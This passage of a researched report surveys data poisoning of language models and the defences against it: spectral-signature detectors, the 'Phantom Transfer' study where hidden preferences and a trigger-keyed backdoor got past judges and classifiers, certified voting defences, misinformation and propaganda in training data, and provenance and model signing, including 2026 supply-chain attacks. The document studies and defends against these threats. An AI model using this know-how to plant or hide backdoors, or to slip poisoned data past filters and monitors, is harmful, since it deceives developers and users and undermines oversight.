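Before tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points on a dose of about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. Tuning removed most of the effect, with a larger share removed in larger models. These figures are for poison written like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers wrote the claims as ordinary text without speaker labels, the largest model's shift after tuning was −0.3 points, even at the highest dose.

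This is reassuring about crude attempts to sway a model's opinions, at least in models of this size, but less so about backdoors, since the one in Hu and colleagues' agent survived clean post-training.

### Searching for outliers

The best-known detector made specifically for backdoors comes from image recognition. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data. They then take all the examples with the same label, such as "bird", and give each one a score:

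τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the list of numbers that the network computes internally for training example xᵢ, R̄ is the average of those lists over all examples with the same label, and v is the direction in which they vary most. A backdoored network relies heavily on the trigger, so the poisoned examples tend to lie far from the rest along v and get high scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from scratch.

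On CIFAR-10, a standard image set with 5,000 small images per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked on about 90% of test images. After the deletion step, the error rate on images containing the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean network's. Activation clustering, a related method, sorts the same kind of internal numbers into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect.

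Tran and colleagues also prove when their method must work. If ε is the poisoned share of a label's examples and σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction, the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, μ_c and μ_p, must satisfy

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At 5% poison, the proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it requires about 4,900σ. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still find poison at smaller distances, but the proof offers no practical assurance when poison is this rare. Web text also has no labels like "bird" to divide it into groups.

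Even with images, an attacker can make poisoned examples hard to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and gave the detector the label to examine. The detector was set to flag 135 images, but in most of the tests none of the flagged images was poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to coding models, using attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the training examples poisoned. An attacker needs to poison a far smaller share of pretraining data than that.

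Any detector has trouble when poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches all 250 but also wrongly flags 1% of clean documents (a 1% false-positive rate). It will flag about 10 million clean documents, so only about 1 in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned. One person reading a document a minute would need more than 80 working years to check them all. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4 million.

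But a developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove 1% of the data, which is little compared with what the pipeline already discards. The deletions would do more harm if they fell mostly on one valuable kind of text, as they did with technical documentation under FineWeb's rule. Catching enough of the poison is harder. A detector that finds 90% of it would leave 25 of 250 poisoned documents in the data, but an attacker who planted 2,500 would still have 250 left.

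False positives matter more in post-training, where datasets are small and examples cost money. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues therefore made a near-zero false-positive rate the first requirement for their filters in *Insider Training*. Some filters flagged unusual samples, but the researchers found it surprisingly hard to keep false positives low and detection rates consistently high. Filtering out a known dangerous subject is easier, because the developer can describe what to remove.

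### Poison with nothing to find

All these detectors rely on a poisoned example containing some sign of the poisoning, but subliminal learning shows that it may not. In the original experiments, researchers gave a model a preference for a certain animal and had it write strings of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, which made it less useful to attackers.

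Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed much of that limit. They told a "teacher" model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that a list of keywords or a language model linked to the target. The remaining answers looked like an ordinary dataset for teaching a model to be brief. They trained other models on this dataset, including some from different companies, and asked each 50 questions about its favourite things.

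The researchers tested 11 defences, one of them a control that deleted 10% of the samples at random. The strongest gave the defender knowledge that no real defender would have. In one, a language model judge reviewed each sample using a full description of the attack and its target. Another used a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's target after training on the filtered data.

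| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
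| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples, about as many as it might flag in clean data. These low rates were not due to a poor judge, because in control tests simpler versions of the judge and the word-frequency filter caught every sample of an older attack that used an odd trigger. No defence reliably stopped the attack, though paraphrasing cut three of the four rates for this model by at least half, which is more than the marginal reductions Draganov and colleagues describe. With only 50 questions, chance could easily move a figure by ten points or more.

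The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned an unrelated politician. The backdoor survived paraphrasing and the fully informed judge, even though half of the 50,000 training examples were clean.

However, the setting favours the attacker. Apart from the backdoor test, the main datasets were entirely poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a small group that differs from a clean majority, and such a dataset has no clean majority. The attack also depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 samples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Someone who controls a few hundred web pages could not poison that large a share of a pretraining set. The results were also unpredictable. After training on similar data, Alibaba's Qwen3 named Reagan 96%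 of the time, while Google's Gemma 4 did so only 6% of the time.

The realistic victim is a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset written by someone else's model. This is common, and such a dataset can easily be poisoned throughout. Nobody yet knows which features of the text transmit the preference. Draganov and colleagues suspect subtle habits of wording that many models associate with the same subjects, because open-ended requests transmitted the preference better than factual ones. They recommend auditing the trained model in addition to any filtering of its data.

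### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence guarantees that a given answer would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training examples, whatever those examples contained, without trying to recognise the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) achieves this by splitting the training data into k separate parts, training one model on each part and returning the models' most common answer.

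A rule based only on an example's content decides which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example affects only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is therefore safe against

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 701 for one answer and 200 for the next. Then ρ is 250. If an attacker turned 250 of the votes, the count would be 451 to 450 and the answer would stand. Editing an example counts as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different part.

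*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a cleanly trained model. But with k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 poisoned documents. Withstanding 250 therefore takes at least 500 models, or slightly more if ties are resolved in the attacker's favour, and each model learns from only a small part of the data.

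Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote works well for handwritten digits. Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 images among 1,200 models, which were 77% accurate on average but 96% accurate when they voted. For half the test images, the result was guaranteed to withstand 448 changes to the training data. On CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to recognise, a vote of 50 models was 70% accurate and the typical guarantee covered nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the typical guarantee to five changes, because the individual models had become too weak to agree.

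The same trade-off rules the method out for pretraining. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 500 parts would leave each model 11.8 billion. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters, far short of Olmo 3's 32 billion. Training 500 full-sized models instead would cost about $1.4 billion, at the earlier estimate of $2.75 million each, and would need 500 times as much text. In either case, the developer would have to run all 500 models to produce each word of an answer, and the guarantee would still not cover an attacker who could plant thousands of documents.

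*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several models. A much better scheme may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the learner makes the best use of its data, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

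Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting from labels to generated text, which is harder because changing one word changes the context for every later word. They also added a guarantee against a specific harmful output, since changing "You should" to "It is best to" does no damage. Their method could certify an agent's choice of tool against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with real backdoors, it cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for each answer remains too slow, which they describe as an open problem.

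A developer who knows where each fine-tuning example came from can avoid that drawback. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train one model on each supplier's data and use the models together to write new training answers. In the simplest version, the method gives each possible next word the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model trained on one supplier's data gives an unwanted word a 60% chance and another model gives it 1%, the method uses 1% before rescaling. The developer then trains one new model on the jointly written answers, so users run only that model.

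Narang and colleagues report that this method suppressed several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including preferences passed on by subliminal learning, while keeping the skill that the suppliers' datasets had in common. It does not offer the kind of guarantee that the voting schemes do. It assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Two suppliers who generated their data with the same model could break that assumption without knowing it, so the developer needs to know how each supplier made its data as well as who supplied it.

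## What do misinformation filters protect against?

Misinformation filters work best against sources and subjects that a developer can name in advance. Most don't test whether a statement is true. Those that do usually check a finished model's answers, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that check.

| Filter | What it examines | When it runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
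| Source blocklist | The web address | Before training | The same text on an unlisted site |
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to examples of good writing | Before training | Well-written falsehoods |
| Topic filter | Words tied to a subject | Before training | False claims about any other subject |
| Knowledge-base check | Whether a claim matches stored facts | Usually on the model's answers | Claims the knowledge base doesn't cover |
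| Output classifier | Resemblance to known bad answers | On the model's answers | New kinds of bad answer |

A quality classifier like the one used for Olmo 3 does not check whether a text is accurate. If a bicycle repair page explained clearly how to refit a brake but gave a dangerously low torque for the bolt, it would score about as well as a correct page. A forum post with the right torque and poor spelling might score worse.

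### Medical falsehoods in training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues at New York University measured what happens when false medical text gets through. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular open training dataset, with AI-written medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and gave the models prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

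Replacing 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the replaced data at one million tokens out of 100 billion, a little more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%, but does not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 10%, a relative increase would bring the rate to about 10.5%, and a percentage-point increase would bring it to 14.8%.

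The accurate medical text in the rest of the dataset did not fully offset the false claims. Later training on clean examples might have weakened their effect, as it weakened the preference for certain companies that Graf and colleagues planted.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks contain a fixed set of questions, few of which are likely to concern the claims an attacker has chosen. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that developers and hospitals should not use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

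Alber and colleagues' defence checks answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores facts as pairs of terms joined by a relation, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for matching relations in the graph, and flags the answer if it can't find them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall). Artsi and colleagues report that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful (its precision), but their combined score of 85.7% implies a precision nearer 80%.

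Precision would fall in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80% would mean that the program also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If only one answer in 100 were harmful, it would flag about 24 in 100, and roughly one in 25 of those would be harmful. A doctor who saw that many false alarms would probably ignore the warnings.

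The checker works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so a hospital that uses an open-weight model can add it. But it doesn't change the weights, so someone who uses the same poisoned model without the checker gets the false claims unfiltered, and the benchmark scores don't reveal the poisoning.

### The Pravda network

Some publishers appear to write for AI systems rather than for people. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that republishes Russian propaganda in many languages. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded that its purpose was to influence chatbots.

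NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that a Russian fake news network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 that cited Pravda included a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

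Their explanation is the data void, a topic with so little reliable reporting that a search returns whatever is there. No chatbot cited Pravda in response to the three prompts about broad claims that established news outlets had already debunked. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts, five of which were NewsGuard's own, so the rate for narrow questions was about 11%. Few people would ask such questions unless they had already come across the story.

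Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it. The Decoder's breakdown lists answers that debunked the falsehood separately, so this can't explain the whole gap. NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, so it is hard to determine what explains the rest.

The two explanations also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a deliberate campaign would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale. But a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many data voids without targeting them. Lawfare treats accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation as separate problems that both occur, which seems right, though the user gets an equally wrong answer either way.

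### Training or live search?

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while it answers. A cited link shows that the chatbot fetched a page, not that the page had changed the model's weights. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its search tool and can block a domain immediately, but it is much harder to remove text that has already shaped the weights.

Clean training data would not protect a model that searches the web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models state media articles about territorial disputes and found that the models' answers moved towards the publishing country's claims. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the largest effect.

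A July 2026 audit suggests that the problem persists. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary force. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. They rejected or debunked claims in 52% of answers, and in 30.9% they discussed the subject without revealing that the EU and the United States had sanctioned the source. These figures don't show a trend since 2025, because Demos used a different outlet and different questions.

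OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Mistral, whose open-weight Mistral Small 3.2 had supported one of the claims, said that its finished product adds reasoning and scans the material it reads. That is a fair defence of the product, but people who download an open-weight model don't get those additions.

Evidence that propaganda enters training data is harder to find. In DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda's English-language site. They found 37 articles up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a single monthly archive of two billion pages.

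They then tested whether such material reaches a model. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model, which had not been through assistant training, completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

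The same test failed on a second Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also held many pages from a Chinese operation, but the ones the researchers checked contained no article text, because the sites load it with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. The researchers could not test Pravda itself because most of its articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

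DFRLab calls training data "already compromised", a stronger claim than these results support. A model that can recite an article does not necessarily present its claims as true. DFRLab also cites the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can poison a model, but they used a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the data, whereas there is a vast amount of other reporting on the war in Ukraine.

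Evidence of influence through training is stronger for ordinary state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that multilingual training data contained text coordinated by the Chinese state. Further training on this text made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Comparing countries, the team found more pro-government answers in the languages of those with less press freedom. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the training experiment shows a causal effect.

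### Removing a whole subject

The clearest success for filtering comes from an experiment that filtered text by subject rather than accuracy. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) wanted an open-weight model that would know little about dangerous biology even after someone tried to teach it. Accurate text on this subject is more dangerous than false text, so filtering out falsehoods would not have helped.

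The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter used a list of technical terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with possible links to weapons. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier determined whether to remove it. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every such document, which eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

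The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general tests. On a test of threat-related biology, they did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the filtered-out subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

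Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Withstanding such training is an advantage of filtering for open-weight models, because people constantly fine-tune them for harmless reasons.

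Filtered models still answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A filtered model with a search tool is therefore much less safe than the same model without one.

The resistance to fine-tuning is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run several thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the biology test and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to create. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper says that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The experiment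 supports a narrower claim about how fairly small models that were not trained as assistants answer multiple-choice questions.

### Why a known subject is easier to filter than unknown poison

O'Brien and colleagues could describe what they wanted to remove and could collect thousands of examples of it, which nobody can do for an unknown backdoor. An attacker would also write text to get past a filter, which virologists don't do when they write papers.

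Mistakes also do less harm when a filter removes a technical subject than when it screens for poisoned documents. If a filter misses 5% of the documents about a large technical subject, the model still loses most of what it would need to learn it, whereas a few missed poisoned documents may be enough for a backdoor. Wrongly removing some harmless documents is also tolerable when the subject is narrow. The filtered biology models lost about a twelfth of their documents without any measured harm to their general abilities.

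After training, the developer can check the result by giving the model a biology exam, but no comparable exam exists for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Filtering helps less when the target is an attitude rather than precise knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data, and they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks any better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge depends on a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant does not. A political slant is probably more like such a tendency. Draganov and colleagues passed on preferences through answers about unrelated subjects, which also suggests that attitudes do not depend on a small set of documents.

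Medical misinformation falls somewhere in between. A developer can name the subject, such as vaccines, without knowing which false claims someone will plant. Removing everything about vaccines would stop the model from learning those claims, but the model would then be a poor medical assistant and would depend on whatever a search returned.

### Disputed claims, lost text and small languages

Critics object that somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation. A knowledge graph can record which drug treats which disease because specialists largely agree, but it can't resolve a political dispute such as who should govern Crimea, where Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions. A developer can avoid some of these disputes by filtering on conduct, for instance by removing sites that hide who runs them. That rule would catch the fake human rights group in the Demos audit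 without anyone having to judge its claims, but it would miss a broadcaster that openly belongs to a government.

Even the label "state-controlled" can change. Li and colleagues rely on a database that moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to state-controlled in 2025. All the US state media pages in their English data would have counted as independent before the change, but 58.3% counted as state-controlled after it. A blocklist that followed the label would have dropped years of old articles because the database reclassified their publisher.

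Blocklists can also miss enough propaganda that developers turn to cruder methods. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. They removed web domains that spread propaganda, including ones banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the documents.

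This method can't distinguish propaganda from an article that refutes it, since both use the same keywords. It may create a data void inside the model, leaving it with less information about the subjects on which propagandists are most active. Chatbots in Alyukov and colleagues' study did best on false stories that reliable outlets had already debunked, so those refutations are worth keeping. Text in the other languages still covers the same events, which limits the loss, and a second, more careful check would reduce it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding the classifier to the final stage cut the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

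Misinformation filters could do the most harm to languages with little text online. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual dataset, and that state-controlled outlets published 58.5% of those. Removing the controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur text. Even people who distrust the Chinese government may want to keep some of that text, because the controlled category includes Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur. A blanket rule against state media would hurt other small languages with less justification. It would remove 6.8% of the Māori pages, all of them from outlets classed as independent.

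Doing nothing also has a downside, because the balance of sources is changing. Among state media pages in FineWeb's English data, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked AI crawlers. State media make up only 0.19% of all pages in the English data, so the shift matters less there than it would in Uyghur or Belarusian.

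For a small language, adding independent text is probably better than deleting a tenth of the existing text. Repeating scarce text, as Tilde did up to 2.5 times for its smaller languages, does not have the same benefit because it also repeats any propaganda in that text. A developer could also keep state media articles and label each one with its publisher's name during training. The model might then learn to tell a government's claims from other reporting, but this depends on an accurate record of who published each article.

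## What can provenance metadata and signatures establish?

Labelling an article with its publisher helps only if the label is correct. Most provenance metadata on datasets and models is whatever the uploader entered. A digital signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are accurate, lawfully obtained or free of poison.

### Records for datasets and media files

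A datasheet is a set of written answers about a dataset, including why and how its makers collected the data, how they processed it, what they intended it for and who maintains it. Somebody has to read each one, and Longpre, Mahari and colleagues point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that this becomes impractical for developers who combine hundreds of datasets.

Newer formats record similar information in a form that programs can read. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's creators, licence, files and internal structure, and can include a hash for each file. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes standards for data that businesses exchange. These include fields for who issued the data, how they produced it, its history, its permitted uses and whether the people in it consented. A program can check that the fields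 are filled in, but usually not whether the entries are true.

Anyone with a file can check whether it has changed by recomputing its content hash and comparing it with the recorded one, as in the earlier remedy for altered web images. Hashing each document in a dataset separately shows which ones changed, which a single hash for the whole dataset can't do.

Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is the main standard for individual photographs, videos and sound recordings. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, together with a hash of the content. If someone alters the content and leaves the old record in place, verification fails.

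Removing the record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and many websites discard metadata when users upload pictures. Most files never had a record, so a developer can't treat a missing one as suspicious without rejecting most of the web. Some publishers also add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. The watermark can help recover the record when a website strips the metadata by accident, but someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can try to damage the watermark too.

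### How accurate are the labels?

In the best-known check of dataset labels, Longpre and colleagues (2023) studied 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Working with legal experts, they looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, sorted the licences by permitted use, and compared the results with the labels on three websites. Their summary reports that more than 70% of licences were missing and more than 50% were wrong. The audit's counts show that the 50% figure depends on the website and on whether a missing label counts as an error.

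| Website | No licence listed | Label differed from the audit, counting missing labels | Label differed from the audit, among datasets with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 14% |

In 175 of Hugging Face's 309 wrong labels, the site listed a licence but the auditors could find none for the data. Uploaders had often copied the licence of the accompanying code by mistake. The most harmful errors concerned the 432 datasets whose authors had allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face labelled 122 of these as open to commercial use and listed no licence for another 217.

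The auditors reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%, which means that much of the missing information did exist. Finding it took a lot of manual work, which few developers would repeat for every dataset they use.

Later studies suggest that the problem persists, although they use different samples and can't show a trend. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that 74.7% of all datasets and 65.0% of all models on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. They also traced 232,270 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a GitHub application that uses the model. In 62.3% of these chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

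One popular model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and 1,656 of the applications use it. The model's label does not show that, of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms.

Even when all three links had a licence, 37.5% of the chains lost at least one type of licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every type with stricter obligations survived in under 7%. These figures track licence labels rather than legal violations, since a model doesn't necessarily have to inherit the terms of its training data. The same popular datasets appear in thousands of chains, so correcting a few records would fix a large share of the problem. Among datasets with no licence, the top 10% accounted for 89.5% of the cases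 in which a model trained on one had a definite licence.

A licence label may also come without the licence text that gives it legal force. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined datasets and models with common permissive licences, which require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text. They found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked it. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of GitHub applications with the same licences. AI developers seem to have adopted the labels but not the practice of including these files, which software publishers have had decades to get used to.

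### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with details such as their versions and licences. If a component turns out to be unsafe, a company can search its bills for every product that contains it. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats, and both now have fields for AI models and datasets.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much a bill of materials could contain if a program built it from public information. They selected the 97,940 of 2.9 million Hugging Face models that had more than 100 downloads and generated a CycloneDX bill for each. The program copied whatever it found in the model's repository, and the researchers left any gaps.

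Every bill of materials had all the required fields, but these only identify the model and give the bill its basic structure. Fields about the model's limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often missing or poorly filled. The study doesn't show how many developers publish a bill themselves. A generated bill copies any mistakes in the repository, so if the repository lists the wrong licence, the bill does too.

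The biggest gap is training data. According to Jewitt and colleagues' study of supply chains, only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in their metadata. For the rest, a bill of materials might list the software libraries and file formats correctly but omit the training data, which is the component most relevant to poisoning.

### Signing a poisoned model

Until recently, model hubs had no standard way to show that an uploaded file was the one its maker had trained. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends the tool's format and explains how it works.

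Suppose a developer's training set includes 250 poisoned web pages, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and the developer doesn't know about them. The developer publishes a hash of the dataset and trains a model on it. The training system then signs an attestation, a statement of which data, code and settings it used.

Next, the developer signs the finished checkpoint. A model consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The signing tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The developer can sign with a secret key or with Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate after the developer logs in. The certificate is safer because there is no permanent key to steal.

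To verify a downloaded model, the user runs a command that must specify whose signature to expect and which login service confirms that identity, as the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The tool then checks the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

| Check | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | Pass | The dataset has not changed since the developer computed the hash |
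| Training attestation | Pass | The training system signed this account of the data, code and settings |
| Signature on the manifest | Pass | The expected developer signed this list of files |
| Hashes of the model's files | Pass | Nobody has altered the files since the developer signed the list |

The checks all give correct results but miss the model's backdoor, because none of them involves reading the training documents or running the model. Verifying the signature shows only that the user received the file unchanged, including the weights that produce the backdoor. The attestation also doesn't establish whether the developer trained on the declared data, which is a separate and harder problem.

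CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Its claim that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is less careful, because a customer harmed by a backdoor in a signed model could use the signature as evidence that the developer released that exact file.

If a developer signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training, and the developer would then sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on release, which shortens the period in which tampering can go unnoticed.

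Signing works well against someone who alters the weights after release. CoSAI describes it as completely removing the risk that a hub could tamper with a model, but this holds only for users who check the signature and know the signer's identity to expect. A dishonest hub could also offer an older, genuinely signed version with a known fault, unless the user checks the version too.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever fine-tuned the model has to sign the new version. CoSAI proposes linking the signatures so that users can trace a model back to its original maker. But a version isn't necessarily trustworthy because the one before it was, and if any version is unsigned, users can't use the signatures to trace the model back past it.

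### Malicious packages with valid attestations

Software developers have used attestations for longer. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used framework for describing how software was built. A SLSA attestation lists the source code, build service and instructions that produced a package. It helps protect against an outsider who uploads a fake package, because they can't get an attestation from the real project's build service. In two attacks in 2026, however, someone took over the system that issues the attestations.

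On 11 May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the build process of TanStack, a set of popular tools for web developers. The code stole the login token that the build service used to publish packages (SLSA, 2026). The attackers released 84 malicious package files in 42 packages, all with valid attestations. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral, which develops open-weight models.

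The Miasma attack followed on 1 June and affected packages that Red Hat, a large open-source software company, publishes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) reports that attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add code without review. The code made the project's own build service publish malicious packages with valid SLSA attestations. The affected packages had about 80,000 downloads a week in total. The malware stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it.

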